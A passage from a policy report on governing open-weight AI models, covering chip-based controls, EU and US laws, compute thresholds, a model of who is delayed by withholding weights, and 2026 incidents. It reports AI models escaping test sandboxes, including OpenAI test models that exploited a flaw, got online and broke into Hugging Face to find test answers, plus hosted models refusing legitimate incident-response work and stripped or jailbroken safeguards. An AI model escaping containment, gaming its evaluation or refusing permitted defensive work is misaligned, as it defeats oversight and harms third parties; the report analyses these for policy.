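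But people publish weights partly so that a few suppliers do not decide who may use AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a government that runs gpt-oss on an isolated classified network. The government needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate, so it avoids disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Defense Department. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that a developer who publishes weights but keeps the data and computing resources has shared a model without sharing the ability to produce or contest it.

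Each account is right about a different kind of user. The government in the example already has chips, and gpt-oss-120b needs only one per copy. A regional hospital that wants to run K3 needs at least eight of the newest accelerators, and will probably have to rent them from a cloud company or pay a host to run the model. The hospital would then depend on that provider instead of the model's developer. This is still an improvement in one respect, because the hospital can take the same weights to a competing provider, which a Claude customer cannot do with Claude's weights.

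Customers would have less freedom to switch hosts if every host had to apply the same rules. A requirement to check customers could become a list of models that hosts may not run, and American officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Some of the largest cloud providers sell their own models or have invested in other developers, so they could interpret a vague safety rule strictly when a customer wants to run a free model that competes with their products. A narrower rule, with a public list of required checks and an appeal for customers who are turned away, would reduce the risk of abuse without giving up the control.

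The two sides disagree about whether this concentration is desirable, but they rely on the same facts. Customer checks work because there are few suppliers to choose from, which also gives those suppliers power. If cheaper chips or new suppliers reduce that power, open weights will give people more of the independence that supporters hope for, but governments will lose a means of limiting misuse.

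### Gomes's alternative: rules built into the chips

Gomes, who works for the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from the perspective of countries with few accelerators. He argues that open-weight models are one of the main ways these countries can build their own AI capacity, because they cannot afford to train a model but can adapt one. He predicts that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards foreign providers, smuggled chips and other unmonitored channels. The "paradox" in his title is that a policy meant to make AI safer could make its use harder to monitor.

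His evidence for this displacement is indirect. It includes chip smuggling under export controls and a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on chips and office software, but not how many would get hold of a dangerous model that its developer had never published. Someone would have to leak or steal the weights before smugglers could move them.

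Gomes would put safeguards into accelerator chips instead of restricting models. He builds on FlexHEG, a proposal to seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. The second processor could certify a fact such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing anything else about the work. Governments could update the rules it enforces, and any change could require several governments to agree.

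He suggests beginning with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies, to prevent unauthorised copying. Each chip would have to report regularly that it was following the rules, or lose some of its abilities. Chips without an internet connection could use periodically renewed licences that they check locally.

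This would solve some of the problems that defeat customer checks. A stolen account would not change what the chip permits, and the provider would not have to read anyone's data. But the rules fit open-weight models poorly. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little training that the work would fall below almost any threshold for keeping records, the same weakness Gomes criticises in existing laws based on the size of training runs. A limit on copies makes sense for a secret model that might be stolen, but the publisher of an open-weight model already lets everyone copy it. If chips blocked unregistered copies, somebody would have to decide who could register one, and the model would in effect be gated again.

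Gomes writes that his starting rules restrict neither what people build nor how they deploy it, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on copies. None of the three rules would stop a registered user from asking K3 to attack a hospital. For large-scale misuse, he also proposes a cap on how much uncertified work a chip can do. That could hinder someone who wanted to run thousands of attacks at once, but it would not stop small jobs, including a single conversation about a pathogen.

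The technology is also unfinished. Existing secure enclaves, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, mostly work on ordinary processors. Gomes cites tests with DeepSeek models in which accelerators were on average 12 times as fast as those processors, so running a model in an enclave is practical for small models but not yet for one like K3. Older accelerators without the safeguards would also stay in use for years. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, when governments tolerated old equipment while new production met the stricter standard. The comparison fits honest users, who eventually replace their machines, but not attackers, who would have good reason to keep old chips.

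Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering. He thinks chip makers might accept one international standard in exchange for access to markets that export controls now close to them. He also wants regional bodies in Africa, Asia and Latin America to do some of the checking, so that rich countries don't control all of it. The bargain is more attractive to Nvidia than to a Chinese manufacturer, whose government could leave the safeguards out of its own chips.

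## How laws and official reviews treat open models

Controls on chips can limit misuse even after a model's weights are public, but rules for developers have to take effect mostly before then. Of the five sets of rules that matter most to a company that wants to publish a powerful model in Europe or the United States, only the European Union's AI Act lets officials keep such a model off the market.

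| Rules | Who is covered | What a publisher of weights must do | Can officials stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Copyright policy and training-data summary; with systemic risk, also testing, mitigation and incident reports | Yes |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Report at release, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | No |
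| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Models that the National Security Agency (NSA) designates for their hacking ability | Nothing, because the review is voluntary and leaves out open models | No |

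### The European exemption and where it ends

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two.

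A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions for users above a certain size. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

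The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning roughly that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm in the EU. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model should be an exception.

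The exemption stops there because publishing weights substitutes for only some of what the law requires of a developer. People who have the weights can examine the model themselves, so they need less paperwork. But publication doesn't reveal whether the model can help someone build a weapon. It also makes a mistake harder to correct, a point the act's preamble makes about open-source releases in particular. A provider must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due while the model is still in training.

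The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept and hold back any model that exceeds that level. The code also excuses a company from securing a model's weights if a more capable model is already available to download. This clause has the same flaw as the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for weaker closed models, because a single open release can loosen the duty for every company with a less capable model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it must still meet the act's requirements.

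If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the power to restrict is much use against a downloadable model, and only before publication. The act does not make developers wait for approval, so the Commission would have to act between the notification and the release.

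### Disclosure in the American states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. The law counts giving others a model to modify or copy as deployment, so the duty applies to open weights.

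Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a company could comply with a framework that allows it to publish the weights of any model.

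However, a company has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to run worst-case fine-tuning before every open release and then skips the test, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which the law firm Steptoe puts at up to $1 million per violation. The company can avoid this by changing the framework first and publishing its reasons. Illinois's audits should make such promises harder to break unnoticed. Under the other two laws, outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company ran a test it promised.

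The revenue threshold is a poor fit for open models. It spares start-ups and universities from paperwork, but the harm a downloadable model could do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Free downloads bring in no money directly, so a small company could publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without writing a safety framework. California would require only the release report and a report of any critical safety incident the company discovered.

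SB 53 handles the ratchet problem better than most company frameworks do. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class that includes chatbots). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an existing open-weight model gives the same one.

New York came closest to a ban. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. States may still go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps in November towards mandatory safety standards. However, Congress could limit what states do. The law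 firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would suspend certain state AI laws in favour of a federal framework.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued ten days before his administration restricted Anthropic's models, classifies models by their hacking ability. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of that ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

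The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. It doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. Officials made that distinction in August, in a framework they showed to selected companies but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The framework also lacks a clear definition of "state-of-the-art", although Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the review covers only such models.

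Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exclusion. People can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's. The fact that safeguards can be removed is a reason to test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than to skip the test. Competing with China is a real policy goal, but a 30-day review would hardly defeat it, and China's Moonshot kept K3 on its servers for eleven days before publishing the weights.

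A voluntary American review would do little about Moonshot. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But American companies such as Meta and Amazon also publish weights. The framework currently lets the government examine American hosted models but has no arrangement for examining American open-weight ones, even though a mistaken release of weights can't be undone.

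The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily or what would happen if they did.

### Duties that assume somebody is hosting the model

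Several of these rules make more sense for a company that runs its own model. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will allow 72 hours, but both periods begin only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI may notice an attack in its own logs, but a company that published its weights may never hear of one, so it could report nothing and still obey the law. Low incident counts for open models will therefore be poor evidence that they are safe. The federal framework won't solve this problem, because Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found no process in it for public incident reports.

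| Duty | How a host meets it | What a publisher of weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Reads or classifies the traffic | Search forums and code sites for misuse and altered copies; require large hosting companies to share abuse reports |
| Report incidents | Finds many of them itself | Run a public reporting channel and investigate what arrives |
| Correct faults | Changes the model for every user | Publish a fixed version and a warning, and ask hosts to switch |
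| Withdraw the model | Turns it off | Cancel the release beforehand; afterwards, ask hosts and download sites to remove it |
| Prevent theft of the weights | Secures them permanently | Secure them until publication |

The EU's code of practice lists some of these methods, including bug bounties and monitoring of public forums, so an open publisher can satisfy much of the code's wording but may not achieve its purpose. Moonshot could add abuse reporting to its existing contract with its larger hosts, but it would still learn nothing about someone running K3 privately on 16 rented chips. A publisher can compensate only by doing more before release. It can host the model for a few weeks and learn from that traffic, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and test a version retrained for misuse.

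Lawmakers could also put the monitoring duty on the companies that host open models, but none of the five sets of rules clearly does so. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it and republishes the result would normally take on none of the provider's duties.

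### Counting training operations

The European and Californian thresholds both count the arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. The 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the reasoning. Developers have built more capable models by using more computation, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate the count before training begins, when officials still have time to prepare, and can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test.

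A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers train larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most would be far from the frontier, and the AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold.

Anthropic exposed the opposite problem on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes his remark that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding. Vladimir Nesov commented there that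 Mythos and Fable could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Nesov's caution matters because the most dangerous Claude models may well be above SB 53's training threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Even so, a company can reach the frontier with a model below that threshold. Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" if it has trained just one model above the threshold, but it must publish a release report only for models that exceed it. The law would not cover a company that had trained no such model.

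By a rough estimate that leaves out reinforcement learning, the open-weight model K3 probably counts as a systemic risk in Europe but falls well short of a frontier model in California. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the EU's threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens and California's after 160 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, and a similar amount would put K3 between the two thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar point about DeepSeek's models, which SB 53 would not cover although US government tests found them much easier to jailbreak than American ones.

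Distillation makes the count even less reliable. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from computation that another company paid for, but the total for its own model doesn't include most of that computation.

Regulators also can't easily check a model's training computation from outside. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI has no computation figure for about half of the 1,102 notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

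California could lower its threshold. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the important models, along with many unimportant ones.

Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could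 differ greatly in their hacking ability.

### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

A capability test measures the danger much more directly, but its result depends on who runs it and when. Under SB 53, developers choose their own tests and thresholds. In Europe, developers test their models before release, the code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, and the Commission can order its own evaluation. Under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold using classified tests. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training a model on the answers, a problem that may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. It also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests.

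Fortune reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Reviewers then see nearly the same model as the public, but developers have less time to fix any problems the reviewers find. The order covers only hacking, and there is no federal trigger for biology.

The most worrying error is passing a dangerous model. Suppose a test catches dangerous models 95% of the time and developers submit 20 of them over a few years. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Since nobody can recall published weights, a test for open models needs a wider safety margin than the same test for hosted models.

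Computation and capability thresholds work better together than either does alone. Regulators can use the amount of training computation to identify early which developers must prepare for testing, then use the test results to decide what those developers may release. They would also need a way to select smaller models for testing, such as those distilled from a frontier system or those that score surprisingly well on a cheap public test. The EU's power to designate models comes closest to this.

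### What NTIA advised in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended something similar two years earlier. President Biden had asked the department in October 2023 how to treat powerful models with public weights. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

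NTIA treated computation as a rough first filter. Biden's order had defined powerful models partly by size, with a minimum of tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

The agency also described what should lead the government to change its position. Officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. They should consider intervening when a sign crossed its threshold, and restrict access to weights if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA preferred other measures where they would work better, such as controls on the physical materials for a weapon, and warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement with other countries.

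It regarded closed models as the best early warning. Officials were to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. This mattered because restrictions work best before any open model has the ability. By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview was a warning in April 2026, and the runway for hacking was four to seven months, according to the British estimates of July.

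The time between the warning and the open model's release is too short for ordinary lawmaking. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about a year and a half later. A government that waits for the warning before drafting a rule will usually finish after the model is out, so it has to agree on the threshold and the response beforehand. NTIA asked for this but proposed no binding figures. The federal government still has no public threshold for restricting weights, so nobody can show whether NTIA's conditions have been met.

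### Proposals to test open and closed models alike

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open-weight and closed models to go through the same review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that whether to publish the weights is a separate business decision that doesn't remove the risks. His example is Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the later Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason to exempt it from the same testing because of that plan. He adds that K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

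MacCarthy would ban models that fail the review. One objection is that people can strip an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference, because a closed model's host can watch for both and close the accounts involved. His case is stronger without the comparison. If people will remove the safeguards, the review should judge the model without them and fail it if it is then too dangerous.

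MacCarthy thinks such a ban would be enforceable because attackers would need a download site such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, and American law can reach both. NTIA's report contains evidence on both sides. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, which needs no central site, but large models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centres. A ban would therefore make K3 inconvenient for most people to use but barely affect a model that fits on one chip. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and data centres are the main gap in enforcement, and hopes that talks between the United States and China can close it.

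Mandatory testing also requires an agency with the capacity to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to test every frontier release. Late results could still be useful for a hosted model. But once the deadline passed, the developer of an open-weight model could publish it permanently without a result, so a rule for open weights would need to extend the deadline or let the agency stop the release.

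The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes using testing to get more open models published. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer would grant this "safe harbor" only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models instead of Chinese ones, and competition among hosts would keep prices low.

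The offer gives companies a reason to accept outside testing without a new licensing law, but it can also give them a reason to want a wrong result. A company eager to publish its model benefits if the evaluator misses a danger, while one that would rather protect its hosted business benefits if the evaluator finds a danger that isn't there, because it could then keep its antitrust protection and publish nothing. The evaluator would have to be independent enough to resist pressure from both, and would need a fixed threshold, written down before the first model arrives.

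## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

A test can show that an AI model would help attackers, but not how long they would take to get an equivalent if its developer kept the weights private. A foreign intelligence service might steal or build one within months, while a small software company has to wait until somebody publishes one. A mathematical model that Commey built in July 2026 shows that withholding an AI model can delay defenders longer than the attackers its developer most wants to stop. It also shows why this does not by itself justify publishing the weights.

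### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Dispersed defenders are the many companies, volunteers and public bodies that maintain software and protect networks, and they often lack the sophisticated attackers' routes to a substitute.

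The developer already has the dangerous model and chooses one of four policies.

| Policy | Sophisticated attackers | Opportunistic attackers | Dispersed defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only what they find elsewhere | Very little | Mostly what they find elsewhere |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | The model at public release, or a substitute sooner | Very little until public release | A chosen group at once, the rest at public release |
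| Open weights with safeguards | The full model, because they can remove the safeguards | The model, but its refusals deter some of them | The model, with some refusals |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | The full model | The full model | The full model |

Commey ranks these policies by their value to society, counting harm from attacks, benefits such as privacy and competition, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. A developer might rank them differently. A company that sells hosted access earns money from restricting weights even if the restriction gives defenders no head start. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may publish too readily, since others bear most of the harm.

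### When attackers find substitutes faster

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate, so its average wait is one divided by that rate. In the main example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Defenders therefore wait about four and a half months longer than attackers when the model is withheld.

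The formal result also allows for early access being worth more than late access. Let r be a discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years. A group that gets a substitute after T years then has access worth e^(−rT)/r. Averaging this over all the possible waiting times gives, for a group with substitution rate k:

k / (r × (k + r))

This value always rises with k. So under restriction, sophisticated attackers have more discounted access time than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the attackers get 2.09 and the defenders 1.90, while anyone who has the model from the start gets 2.86.

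Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders more depends on the ways of getting access that the two groups don't share. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, attackers and defenders with enough hardware could download it on the same day. A release like that speeds up access for both groups, and any remaining difference comes from things like theft, which defenders won't resort to, or money for chips.

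Publishing the model eliminates everyone's wait, so it most helps the people who would have waited longest. The next table applies Commey's rates to the situation one year after the decision.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year if the developer withholds the model | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Dispersed defenders | 50% | 50 points |
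| Opportunistic attackers | Close to zero | Almost 100 points |

Publishing adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, but it adds the most for opportunistic attackers. If giving defenders the model prevents as much harm as giving it to sophisticated attackers causes, publishing has an 11-point advantage. That advantage disappears if opportunistic attackers together can do a ninth as much harm with the model as sophisticated ones. This comparison also leaves out the harm from a mistake that nobody can undo.

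The advantage can also disappear without any opportunistic attackers. In another of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each attacker gets five times as much use out of the model as a defender does. Publishing then adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

The case for publishing a model is strongest when the attacker of most concern already has an equally good one. If a hostile state has built or stolen such a model, withholding this one no longer affects what the state can do, but it still keeps the model from defenders. Restriction is then justified only if the benefit of stopping other attackers outweighs the loss to defenders.

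### How much a defender-first window buys

A defender-first window gives the chosen defenders a real head start only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The probability of success is:

P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

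The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, however long that takes. The part in brackets is the chance that either happens before the window closes.

If defenders are slow and need two years on average (m = 0.5), while attackers find a substitute in three months on average (s = 4), the fraction is 0.111. With a one-year window, the bracket is 0.989, so P is 0.11. Extending the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine.

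With m = 2.5, defenders need about five months on average, and with s = 0.95 attackers need just over a year. A six-month window then gives 0.725 × 0.822, or about 0.60.

| Defenders' rate (m) | Attackers' rate (s) | Window (t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 0.80 |

In this example, doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window. A developer might therefore gain more by paying people to write and install patches than by waiting another six months. Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems rather than to a date.

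These rates are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data. At the rates in the second row, a nine-week window, the length of Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, would succeed about a third of the time. But the formula describes a single typical deployment, whereas Anthropic's programme involved thousands of flaws. Most of the flaws it reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

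The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for a model that is far ahead of its rivals. It allows a substitute to appear on the first day, although a competitor needs months to catch up. If attackers could not get a substitute for the first four months, a four-month window would succeed 57% of the time with m = 2.5, compared with 50% under the formula. But the formula also leaves out faulty patches and the risk that a chosen defender leaks the model, so the true figure could be lower.

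### Which policy wins, and how often

With the main set of rates and values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

Commey then varied 13 inputs together across 2,048 settings and recorded the best policy in each. The inputs included both groups' substitution rates, the harm that opportunistic attackers do and the wider benefits of open weights. A second run used wider ranges for every input.

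| Policy | Share of settings won, reference ranges | Share won, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In a third run, with narrower ranges, controlled access was the best option in only 7.7% of the settings. Its share quadruples between the narrowest and widest ranges, although no evidence about the world has been added. The percentages are shares of the settings Commey chose to examine, so the 43.6% does not mean that publishing with safeguards has a 43.6% chance of being right.

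Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of the settings in which sophisticated attackers were slowest to find a substitute and 12.9% of those in which they were fastest, as the argument about delay predicts. The harm done by opportunistic attackers mattered much more: as it went from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share for controlled access rose from 2.5% to 38.2%. That share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the wider benefits of openness increased. The paper's results therefore depend at least as much on how many people would misuse an easily available model, and how much good it would do everyone else, as on who is delayed.

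The strong result for open weights with safeguards depends on a generous assumption. The main example assumes that safeguards anyone can remove still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. That might be true of people who download the original model and never alter it. It is less plausible once somebody has published a copy without safeguards, since an opportunistic attacker can download that copy just as easily.

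Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured but a real decision would need, including how long attackers take to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate security work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, 2026. They got in through a malicious dataset that made one of its servers run their code, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the attack but doesn't identify who was responsible, because the company didn't yet know.

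The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had been testing its models' hacking ability, with their refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the test machines with software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI later investigated and concluded that the main driver was an internal research model it had never planned to release.

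To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried hosted models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model there also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside its systems.

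Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks argued from the episode that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and said the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

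The incident shows that a defender can have an account with a leading provider and still be unable to use its model in an emergency. GLM-5.2 was not the best model available, but it was good enough for reading logs, so in Commey's terms Hugging Face had an adequate substitute straight away.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most capable models. Hugging Face had staff who could set up GLM-5.2 and machines to run it on, which a small hospital would not have. Nobody ran the same analysis on several models to measure how often each refused or how much GLM-5.2 sped up the work. A hosted account with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI gave Hugging Face after the attack, would probably have prevented the refusals. Commey suggests arranging such access in advance through an emergency mode for identified responders that covers one incident at a time and keeps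 a log for later review. A private copy would still have a clear advantage, because the victim would not have to send sensitive data to another company.

Attackers can also use the permissiveness that helped Hugging Face. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, the day before the attack began, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The model that did the damage was one OpenAI had withheld from everyone. Keeping a model private limits who can use it, but doesn't by itself control what the model does during its developer's own tests. Because no copies had left the company, OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the model.

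### Which models attackers use

The evidence so far shows attackers using both open-weight and hosted models, and much of it involves hosted ones. Withholding open weights would therefore probably slow attackers less than it would if they relied mainly on open-weight models.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco's security research group Talos recovered from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Lawfare describes a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The militant group Boko Haram has used mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious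 Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found supposedly independent criminal AI services that relied on jailbroken, hosted commercial models.

None of this evidence shows what share of attacks use hosted or open-weight models. Talos looked at machines with hosted tools, so it was bound to find them. The security firm CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, according to Transmit Security, but people also talk most about the best-known product. Private use of an open-weight model leaves no record with a provider, so investigators probably miss more of it than of hosted use.

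There are signs that open models are becoming more important to attackers. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, reports that attackers gained easy access to open-source AI in the first half of 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. The NCSC explained that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

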